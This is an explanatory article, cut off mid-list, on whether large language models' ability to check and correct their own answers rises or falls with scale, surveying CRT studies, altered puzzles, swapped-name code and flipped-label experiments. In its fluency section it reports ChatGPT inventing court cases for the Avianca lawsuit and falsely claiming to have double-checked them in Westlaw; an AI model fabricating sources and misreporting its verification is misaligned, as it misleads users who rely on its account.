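# Reflection, pattern-matching and scale in large language models

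## What reflection, pattern-matching and scale mean for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people use them to answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. The text is fluent whether or not it is correct, so it matters how well a model can check and correct what it has written. Researchers disagree about whether this ability improves as models get larger. Some argue that larger models rely more on similarity to their training text, so they write well but correct their mistakes poorly. Others argue that larger models reason better and catch more of their own mistakes.

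In this dispute, reflection means examining an answer or a line of reasoning and correcting any errors. Pattern-matching means producing an answer because it resembles text in the training data, without working it out for the particular case.

### How a model writes

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one of the likely entries, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a text of n tokens is therefore a product of n predictions:

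P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

These predictions depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, an algorithm changes the parameters step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next at each point in a huge body of text. The penalty for each token is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that token, so the penalty is close to zero when P is high and large when P is low. The penalty reflects truth only to the extent that people tend to write true things. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using sample answers or rewards.

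A forward pass is one run of the input through the network, and it produces one token. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, describe it as automatic and unidirectional, meaning that the text passes through the layers of artificial neurons in order and never goes back. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a token that is hard to work out gets no more layers than an easy one. This puts formal limits on what a single pass can compute.

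A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, and all later passes can use it too. In a model with L layers, an immediate answer relies on L sequential layers of computation, while an answer that follows T written tokens can draw on roughly T × L. Hagendorff and his co-authors compare the text to a notepad that serves as external short-term memory. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made a similar comparison in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He told Dwarkesh Patel that knowledge in the parameters is only a "hazy recollection" of the training documents, whereas the text in front of the model works like working memory.

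A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain first, usually by rewarding correct answers. It is still an open question whether these chains count as reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled", although an OpenAI reasoning model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics that May.

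Writing out the steps can change a model's answer to a simple arithmetic problem. *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* (Nagel 2024), a philosopher's essay on the value of reflection, reproduces a model's answers to a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After seeing one solved example, the model answered 50. Nagel conjectures that it continued a surface pattern. The numbers in the example add up to 10 and its answer was 11, while the numbers in the apple problem add up to 49. When the example spelled out its steps, the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Nagel points out that the model was imitating the example both times, but that the second time it followed a deeper pattern that tracks what happens to the apples. A chain of thought therefore gives a model room to work a problem out, but doesn't guarantee that the model will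 use that room or avoid pattern-matching.

### Why fluency is no evidence of checking

A language model is likely to write that it has checked something wherever a person would write that. Nagel's main example is a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023 the passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents and received several court cases that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that "upon double-checking" it had found the case, and that legal databases such as Westlaw carried it. That version of ChatGPT had no access to Westlaw. But its training text would have included passages that named such databases when explaining where a case comes from, and Schwartz's question called for a similar passage.

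According to Nagel, two further mechanisms made a retraction unlikely. The invented case was already part of the conversation, which made a supporting story a more likely continuation than a retraction. Post-training made a retraction less likely still, because the people who rated answers preferred ones that sounded substantial and often could not tell whether they were true.

A language model can admit an error without correcting it. Nagel gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizzas for a tournament, to which the answer is 39, and told it to reply in one short sentence. It replied 61. Asked to explain, it calculated 41, wrote that its original computation contained a mistake, and then arrived at 64. This is a single trial with an old model, but it shows why the wording of a correction cannot measure reflection. An experimenter needs to know the right answer and compare it with the model's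 answers before and after the correction.

### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the research borrows its vocabulary from psychology. Dual-process theories, which Daniel Kahneman popularized, divide human thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on mental shortcuts. System 2 is slow and takes effort. It handles logic and planning, and can override a first impression.

The terms reached machine learning some years before ChatGPT. *ThinkSum* (2022), which proposed adding a separate controller to a language model, traces them to work by Yoshua Bengio from 2017 onwards that linked System 2 to concepts expressible in language. Hagendorff and colleagues then applied the distinction to OpenAI's GPT models. They called LLMs System 1 thinkers "on the surface", since each token comes from one automatic pass, but suggested that a chain of tokens can add up to something resembling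 System 2. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey, describes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as emulating System 2. The same year, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, reported in *AI & Human Behaviour* that dozens of studies at the frontier of AI were guided by dual-process theory.

The System 1/System 2 analogy is loose, and the labels can be swapped. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, calls LLMs "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token after another, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes. Both accounts describe the mechanism correctly, but Hagendorff and colleagues look at how the model produces each token, while Roitman looks at how long the whole answer takes.

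A language model also has no separate system that corresponds to System 2. The same network with the same parameters can produce both the quick answer and the long one. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats deliberation as a long chain of thought, a learned habit for settling on one answer when several compete. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) says that people shift between the two modes as a situation demands, and that LLMs do not do so by themselves in the same way. Nagel found, however, that GPT-4 began to write out steps for a word problem without being told to.

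*ThinkSum* complicates any comparison of models by size. Large models can immediately answer some questions that would otherwise take step-by-step work that smaller models cannot do, much as people learn with practice to do at a glance what once took effort. A large model that writes no steps and corrects nothing may have had nothing to correct, so the absence of visible reflection is informative only when the first answer was wrong.

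### A weak and a strict sense of reflection

In the weak sense, a model reflects if it corrects its own errors, for example by replacing a wrong answer with a right one on a second attempt, or by abandoning a bad step in a chain of thought for a better one. This sense depends only on the result, so it includes cases where the model finds the mistake by rereading its own text, much as it would find a mistake in someone else's.

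The strict sense of reflection also requires the model to monitor its own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for this.

- *Privileged access.* The model's report about itself must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. If a simple classifier that sees only the question can predict the report equally well, the report is no evidence of looking inward.
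- *Second-order computation.* The report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". An internal state that merely rises and falls with the guess is not enough.

Singh and colleagues explain the condition of second-order computation in terms of programming. Most programs simply compute with the values they hold. A reflective program can also obtain a description of such a value and base its next step on that description. Every LLM computes with its internal states. It uses them to judge the mood of a film review, for example, and no one calls that introspection. Accurate self-reports don't establish second-order computation either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some internal signal passes a threshold, which could be highly reliable without monitoring anything.

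One of the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined was by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey adds the internal signature of a concept to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Some Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Open models that could detect injections often reported one in these trials too, which suggests that they detected something unusual but not where it came from.

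Later work has not settled the question. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traced such reports to particular internal components and interprets the result as metacognition in a functional sense, while the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) calls the findings on such abilities generally mixed. Lindsey's definition matters more for the dispute about scale, because it excludes cases in which a model infers its own state by reading its own output. Correction in a chain of thought may work this way. Experiments that count corrected answers therefore measure reflection in the weak sense, and a model could score well on them without any self-monitoring.

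### Four things called scale

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, and a larger model, properly speaking, is one with more of them. It can also refer to the amount of training, which researchers measure in tokens of training text or in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. Parameters and training are easy to confuse because developers usually raise them together. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use the standard formula for the loss, the average penalty per token, of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

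loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D. For a given amount of compute, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a developer who follows this ratio trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of parameter count by comparing the two models.

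Some writers use "scale" to mean model generation. A newer model differs from its predecessor in data, post-training and often design, and is not always larger. In his conversation with Karpathy, Patel said that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, is far better than the original GPT-4, which he said had more than a trillion. Studies that compare successive products, as Hagendorff and colleagues did from GPT-1 to GPT-4, vary generation, parameter count and post-training at once.

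A model can generate more thinking tokens, the tokens in its chain of thought, without being any larger. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) treats the number of reasoning steps as a separate dimension of scaling. More steps allow better decomposition and verification, but the survey lists overthinking and compounding errors as the ways they fail. Evidence that longer thinking helps is therefore not evidence that larger models help, or vice versa.

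### The two positions

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treated the effect of scale on reasoning as an open question. Models might solve increasingly complex problems as they grow, or a fundamental limitation might stop the improvement. Neither possibility involves reasoning getting worse, so the claim that growth makes reflection worse needs a separate argument.

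A model can lower its training loss on sums by learning how to add or by storing the sums. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, hypothesise that a small model has to learn the rule, which takes less room than the sums, while a large model has spare capacity and so is under less pressure to learn it. They tested this on very small networks. Karpathy argues that people are bad at memorising and must therefore find patterns "in a more general sense", whereas LLMs are distracted by their memory of the training documents. He would like to remove much of that memory and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving strategies. The training objective may have a similar effect to excess capacity. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, cite work that attributes some failures to next-token prediction, which favours completing a statistical pattern over deliberate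 reasoning.

When a model has stored an answer, it has no derivation to inspect. If asked to check the answer, it is likely to retrieve the same one, and a more fluent model is likely to defend it better. This is an inference from how models store answers to how they correct them. Barron and White discuss sums that a model never saw in training, and Karpathy's complaint is about memory in LLMs generally. Neither source shows that a model with more parameters is worse at revising its answers.

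The opposing case starts from the fact that larger models do better on new text, even though their extra parameters give them more ways to fit accidents of the training text. Finzi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on new text and its loss on the training text. The limit depends on the number of parameters per training token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are coarsely rounded. If developers keep to the best ratio of text to parameters, the first quantity stays constant and the other two shrink as models grow, so the limit tightens. The information a model takes in grows more slowly than its capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models fill their spare capacity with stored answers.

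The disagreement arises only partly because these models receive more text as they grow, while Barron and White kept the data fixed. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger models arrive at simpler representations of the data even when the training set is fixed, by a mechanism that remains unclear. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models*, also conclude that larger models can handle more complex tasks before they rely too heavily on memorisation. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) goes further and maintains that scale reorganises how models represent reasoning, to a degree that differs by subject. A model with a general procedure can run it again, compare the result with its first answer and detect a mismatch. It is again an inference that the model would then correct its answer, because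 the limit that Finzi and colleagues prove concerns the prediction of text, and text includes people defending their mistakes.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*. They argue that a model must reach a certain minimum size to do a reasoning task, and that larger models can do equally well but may overfit if trained too long, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones.

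### What each position predicts

Both positions allow larger models to write better and to give more correct first answers on familiar questions, so these observations cannot decide between them. The positions differ on the correction rate, which is the share of wrong first answers that a second attempt corrects. If the storage argument is right, this rate should stay flat or fall as parameters increase, most clearly on well-known questions that have been altered so that the usual answer no longer fits. If larger models learn general procedures, the correction rate should rise, including on altered questions, without a rise in the overthinking rate, which is the share of correct first answers that a second attempt makes wrong.

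A change in total accuracy cannot stand in for these rates. If a model gets a share a of its first answers right, and c and o are its correction and overthinking rates, a second attempt changes its accuracy by

(1 − a) · c − a · o

Suppose a small model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, then corrects 20% of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 4% of its right ones (o). It repairs 100 answers and spoils 20, a gain of 80. A large model that starts with 900 right answers, with c at 30% and the same o, repairs 30 and spoils 36. Its correction rate is higher, but its score falls by 6. The correction rates are also hard to compare, because the 100 questions the large model got wrong are probably harder than the small model's 500. It would be fairer to give both models the same mistakes to find.

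## Trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive. What is the price of the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

The bat-and-ball problem is the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. The test's three questions need only simple arithmetic, but each has a tempting wrong answer that a quick check would rule out. Psychologists therefore take the 10-cent answer as a sign that someone did not examine their first thought. The right answer is harder to interpret. A person who says 5 cents may have considered 10 and rejected it, may already know the problem, or may have such good intuition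 for sums that they never thought of 10. The test also records only the final answer, so it cannot be used to calculate a correction rate.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

Early work on language models used Frederick's three questions word for word, although the questions and their solutions were probably in the training text. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, the published version of their 2022 preprint, used 150 new problems instead, 50 modelled on each of the originals:

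- *Price problems.* A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more. The camera costs 20 cents, but the tempting answer is 40.
- *Rate problems.* Seven people need seven hours to tailor seven jackets. Four people also need seven hours for four jackets, but the tempting answer is four.
- *Doubling problems.* A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30.

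The researchers added 50 semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a hidden false assumption and require no mathematics. One asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. Anyone who replies "Antoni Gaudí" has overlooked that the church is in Barcelona. When a model gave that reply, they asked it separately where the church was and counted the reply as intuitive only if it answered Barcelona.

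Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, answered all the questions, and 455 people answered four each. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, intuitive (the tempting wrong answer) and atypical (any other wrong answer). The scores of the later models and the human participants on the 150 CRT problems are below, where babbage, curie and davinci are versions of GPT-3 in order of increasing size.

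| | Correct | Intuitive | Atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

Intuitive errors rose steeply as the models grew, well past the human level, and then almost disappeared. Errors on the semantic illusions followed the same pattern. Davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of them, and people did so in 64%. ChatGPT-3.5 identified the false assumption in 74%, and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

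The smaller models did not reflect, so the rising part of this curve is not evidence that reflection declines with scale. When asked about the bats, GPT-1 replied "a lot". Babbage and curie got almost all their correct answers on rate problems, which a model can get right by repeating the number that occurs most often in the question. They tended to do this on the other problems too. A model has to follow a question fairly well before it can fall for the trap in it. Davinci-003 did follow the questions, so it gave the tempting wrong answer even on problems that the smaller models had got right by luck.

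Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain davinci-003's errors, since halving 60 is also arithmetic. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) reported in *Human-like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, a draft they have since withdrawn, that the model got every price problem right once they removed the misleading "more than" phrase. However, that change also makes the problem easier.

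### Did written steps make the difference?

The ChatGPT models gave longer answers as well as better ones. Davinci-003 replied with a phrase such as "30 days", while 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's answers and 85% of ChatGPT-4's contained written reasoning. To test whether the written reasoning explained the improvement, Hagendorff and colleagues had davinci-003 write out its steps and stopped the ChatGPT models from doing so.

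When told "Let's use algebra to solve this problem," davinci-003 wrote out steps every time. Its intuitive answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, because many of its attempts at algebra went wrong in other ways. A similar instruction worked better on the semantic illusions, which require no calculation. When told to check the question for invalid assumptions, davinci-003 answered 54% correctly, up from 18%.

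The researchers then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell from 95% correct to 88%, and its intuitive answers rose from zero to 10%. So written steps helped ChatGPT-4 a little, but it solved most of the problems without them, and both models still did better than the human participants. Kosinski considers this evidence that the models' intuitions may be better than people's (Reese, 2023, *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*).

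In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 150 problems to Jev, a more recent model that returns a probability for each option on a list in a single call and writes no reasoning. Jev chose the correct answer 99% of the time. It was also right on 96% of control versions in which the intuitive answer is correct, so it had not just learned to avoid tempting options. The format made the task easier, though. With 5 cents on the list, a model only has to check that a 5-cent ball means a $1.05 bat and that the two add up to $1.10. The problems had also been public for more than three years by then.

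### Size and post-training

Model size is a poor explanation for the rise in correct answers from 5% with davinci-003 to 59% with ChatGPT-3.5. OpenAI says it made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning davinci-003 for conversation, so Hagendorff and colleagues think the two models are probably about the same size. Intuitive errors increased with size within the GPT-3 family and decreased most sharply between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5, where size probably hardly changed. The results therefore don't support Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), who cite the experiment in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* as showing that errors decrease as the number of parameters increases.

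Post-training did change between davinci-003 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had already trained davinci-002 and davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. That method alone was not enough, since davinci-003 still gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of the CRT problems. For ChatGPT, OpenAI extended the method by having trainers write both sides of sample conversations. This may have trained the model to explain its answers and challenge users' assumptions, but OpenAI has published too little about the training for outsiders to check.

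The third candidate is that ChatGPT had met many problems of this type in training. Hagendorff and colleagues showed how little exposure a model needs. They put solved problems of the same type in front of each question and counted davinci-003's correct answers. On rate problems it went from 2% to 92% after two examples, on doubling problems from 12% to 92% after seven, and on price problems from zero to 78% after thirty. Each type has a shortcut that requires no understanding of the situation. For a rate problem the model can repeat the duration it was given, and for a doubling problem it can subtract one from the total. The price problems yield to a formula:

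cheaper item = (total price − stated difference) / 2

A model that has learned these formulas from its training text will pass all 150 problems by pattern-matching. New wording doesn't prevent this, because the new problems have the same structure as the old ones. Hagendorff and colleagues accept that some models may have solved the CRT items from memory, but find this less likely for the semantic illusions, which have no common formula.

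### Success on fresh items

Current models make almost no intuitive errors on items of the standard type. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an established four-item version of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and a newly assembled one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, answered every item correctly in four runs of 471 simulated people each. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one intuitive answer in 2,400. Human participants gave the intuitive answer to 41% of the new items.

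These scores are more striking because the models were playing characters, some of whom the prompt described as unreflective. Other models did answer in character. Claude Sonnet 5 gave intuitive answers to a third of the established items, the same rate as people after an adjustment for familiarity. Most of these errors disappeared when the researchers turned its thinking off, which suggests that it was using its thinking to stay in character. Its errors are therefore weak evidence of how well it reflects when it is trying to answer correctly.

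The new test doesn't rule out familiarity either. No human answers to it were public before the main models finished training, but between 5% and 32% of participants had seen each item before, so a model trained on a large part of the internet may have seen them too. A stronger test has to change the problem itself. People usually rewrite the problems, although *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models write new CRT items and revise the ones that failed.

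### Altering the puzzle

Researchers can disguise a well-known puzzle and keep its solution, or they can keep the familiar wording and change the solution. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) checks for memorised questions by replacing a character's name, but this proves little because most of the familiar text remains. Avena and colleagues rewrote classic probability paradoxes more thoroughly. Models were nearly perfect on most of the originals, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models still recognised the source, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much they relied on memory.

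One of their puzzles disguises the Monty Hall problem and also reverses its answer. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that does not hide the car, and switching to the last door wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a particular sheep that the contestant wants, an ordinary sheep and a car. The host, who cannot tell the two sheep apart, randomly opens one of the unchosen doors with a sheep behind it, revealing the ordinary sheep.

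If the contestant's own door hides the wanted sheep, the host was certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had an even chance of doing so. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it at all. The three doors were equally likely to begin with, so the chance that the contestant already has the wanted sheep is

1 / (1 + ½ + 0) = 2/3

and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, as in the classic problem.

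In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did the same with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model's answer relied on a trick that wasn't there. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right and 50.5% of the originals.

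Fascendini and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorized the riddles. They showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve the original versions of the riddles they remembered best, and less likely to solve the altered versions. This is better evidence of pattern-matching than the drop in accuracy alone, because it links the errors to particular remembered texts. Memory also affects the comparison with people, because the researchers excluded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so the people they counted had no remembered solution to mislead them.

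A question that ends in "How is that possible?" nearly always has a trick, so it is reasonable for a model to answer as if there is one. Fascendini and colleagues grant this but reply that the model still hasn't examined what the question requires. A related objection is that models may treat the change in an altered puzzle as a typing error and answer the question the user probably meant. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested this on 158 pairs of simple Chinese puzzles. One original puzzle asks when two cars will meet if they set out from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the altered puzzles. They still scored 47 points lower when the prompt stated that the question was correct and told them to take it literally.

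### Reasoning models on altered puzzles

In early 2025, a long chain of thought seldom stopped a model from giving a remembered solution that did not fit. OpenAI's o1 scored 86% on Yan and colleagues' original puzzles and 30% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. On the altered puzzles, GPT-4.5, which does no long thinking, scored 27%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with thinking and 27% without it. Thinking helped more in *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), which used 149 variations on 25 classic logic puzzles. Prompts that called for structured thinking reliably improved the results, but models still did much worse than on the originals, often because they reproduced a stock solution that no longer applied.

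Thinking made more difference to the 2026 models that Avena and colleagues tested. On 20 counterintuitive probability problems, nearly every model did better with a chain of thought, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest at 84%. The average over all models and settings was 59%, compared with 96% on textbook exercises. This result and the one from the Chinese puzzles do not show how much reasoning models improved in the year between them, because 20 problems is a small sample and the problems test more mathematics than the puzzles do. The riddle experiment does not show this either, because Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models with thinking off and asked for a one-sentence explanation.

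### Larger and smaller models on the same traps

In comparisons between current products, the larger model does not consistently do better. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of policies. When the true effect was counterintuitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 73.5% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 was right 64.8% of the time. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, the older GPT-4o Mini came last in many categories. But on questions that depend on a negation or an exception, it came first with 73%, and GPT-5.4 in thinking mode came last with 47%. The models in both comparisons differ in generation and training as well as size.

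Yan and colleagues' results include a cleaner comparison, between the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5. On the original puzzles, the smaller model scored 35% and the larger one 66%. On the altered puzzles, where the familiar solution fails, they scored 13% and 19%. Doubling the parameters brought a gain of 31 points on the original puzzles and 6 on the altered ones. The storage argument predicts that the gap between the two kinds of puzzle will widen in larger models, but it does not explain why the larger model also did better on the altered puzzles.

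## Tests that set memorised habits against a new rule

When a model fails an altered puzzle, it can be hard to tell whether its memory of the original misled it or the new version was too hard. In other experiments, researchers give the model a prompt with a new rule that contradicts a pattern that appeared many times in its training data. A model that follows the rule has overridden a memorised habit. Two such experiments from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are better at this.

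### Swapped function names

In the programming language Python, `len` gives the length of something and `print` displays it on the screen. A program can redefine these names, and the first line here swaps them:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the swap, `print` returns the length of an object and `len` displays whatever it is given, so the function needs the line `len(print(x))` to display the length of x. The usual `print(len(x))` would display x itself and then stop with an error.

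Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 prompts like this one from functions in public code repositories. Each prompt contained the swap, the function's name and a description of what the function does. The researchers compared the probability a model gave to the rest of the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version with the two names exchanged. They measured the loss, which is −log of the correct version's share of their combined probability. A model that gives the correct version a 10% share has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The loss can therefore keep rising after accuracy has reached zero.

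Accuracy was zero for every model tested this way. In some families, the larger models were also more confident in the wrong version. The correlation between size and loss, both on a log scale, was 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-3, 0.94 for Meta's OPT and 0.94 for InstructGPT, which OpenAI post-trained to follow instructions. Loss changed little with size in CodeGen, a family trained on code, and showed no clear trend in Google's FLAN-T5. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but there were only two Codex models. Few families came in more than four or five sizes. "Size" here covers both parameters and training data.

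The researchers showed chat models the two programs side by side and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. In a few conversations run by hand, the researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hints over several rounds, but neither found the solution. Only these conversations gave a model the chance to correct its answer, and there were too few to compare models by size.

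### Flipped labels

The second experiment used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples for each of two labels and then a new item to classify. They flipped the labels in the examples. In a task using film reviews, for instance, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the model's answer against the new item's true label, so a model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its usual score, and one that follows them falls below 50%.

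The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% over several tasks with ordinary labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Both scores measure agreement with the ordinary labels, so the model would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. Its score of 22.5% means it followed the new rule most of the time. Small models' scores hardly changed and seldom fell below 50%.

The best evidence that size matters here comes from Google's PaLM, whose versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. With all the labels flipped, the lowest score in the family was 31%. The other families are harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not published the sizes of the InstructGPT models, and even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to about 50%. Jerry Wei and colleagues count GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models. But it has nearly three times as many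 parameters as the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, so parameter count alone does not determine whether a model follows the flipped labels.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". The model then had no habit to overcome, but it could learn what each label meant only from the examples. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models scored at about chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

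Post-training had a mixed effect. Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, was better than PaLM at learning what "foo" and "bar" meant, by 9.6 points at the smallest size. But with flipped labels it never scored below chance against the original labels, so it was less able than PaLM to override their usual meaning. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes another form of post-training that reversed this loss, in which models are trained on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels. Models of every size then followed flipped labels much better than instruction-tuned ones did, although the training contained no flipped labels.

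More recent small models still have difficulty with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight flipped examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct agreed with the flipped labels on about 52% of film reviews, close to chance. One flipped example had lowered its accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. The examples had weakened the old habit, but the model had not learned the new rule. Eight examples is far fewer than the 32 in the earlier experiment, so the model might have done better with a longer prompt.

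### How both results can be true

The difference between the two results must come from the tasks, because text-davinci-002 was tested in both experiments. It followed flipped labels well, but did worse on the Python task than an older GPT-3 model of the same size. The label experiment demonstrates its rule 32 times, while the Python prompt states the swap once and never shows it in use. The Python habit is probably also stronger, since almost all the Python code in a model's training data uses `print` and `len` in the usual way.

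Suppose a model has a habit of strength h, each statement or example of the new rule adds evidence of weight e, and the model follows the rule when n pieces of evidence outweigh the habit:

n · e > h

If h is the strength of a model's habit and e is the evidence it takes from each example or statement of the new rule, a small model might have h = 3 and e = 0.05, and a large one h = 6 and e = 0.4. With 32 examples, the evidence adds up to 1.6 for the small model and 12.8 for the large one, so only the large model follows the new rule. With a single statement, both follow their habit, but the large model is more firmly wrong, by a margin of 5.6 against 2.95. These numbers are made up, and evidence may not simply add up, but the sketch shows how greater scale can produce both results by strengthening both the habit and the use of the prompt.

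A model that follows flipped labels may still be copying a pattern without reflection, but from the prompt instead of its training. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that large models are more easily distracted by noise in the prompt than small ones. If so, the sensitivity that lets a large model adopt a new rule will also lead it to adopt mistakes in the examples.

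### The Inverse Scaling Prize

A public contest looked for more tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it attracted 99 submissions and that 11 of them won prizes. The winning tasks are easy for people, whose answers agreed with the official ones at least 98% of the time. The organisers suggest four causes:

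- *Strong memories.* The prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models prefer "fonder". Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit.
- *Imitation of human errors.* If John has a pet, then he has a dog. He has no dog, so he has no pet. The conclusion is valid, but people often get this form of argument wrong, and their mistakes are probably in the training text.
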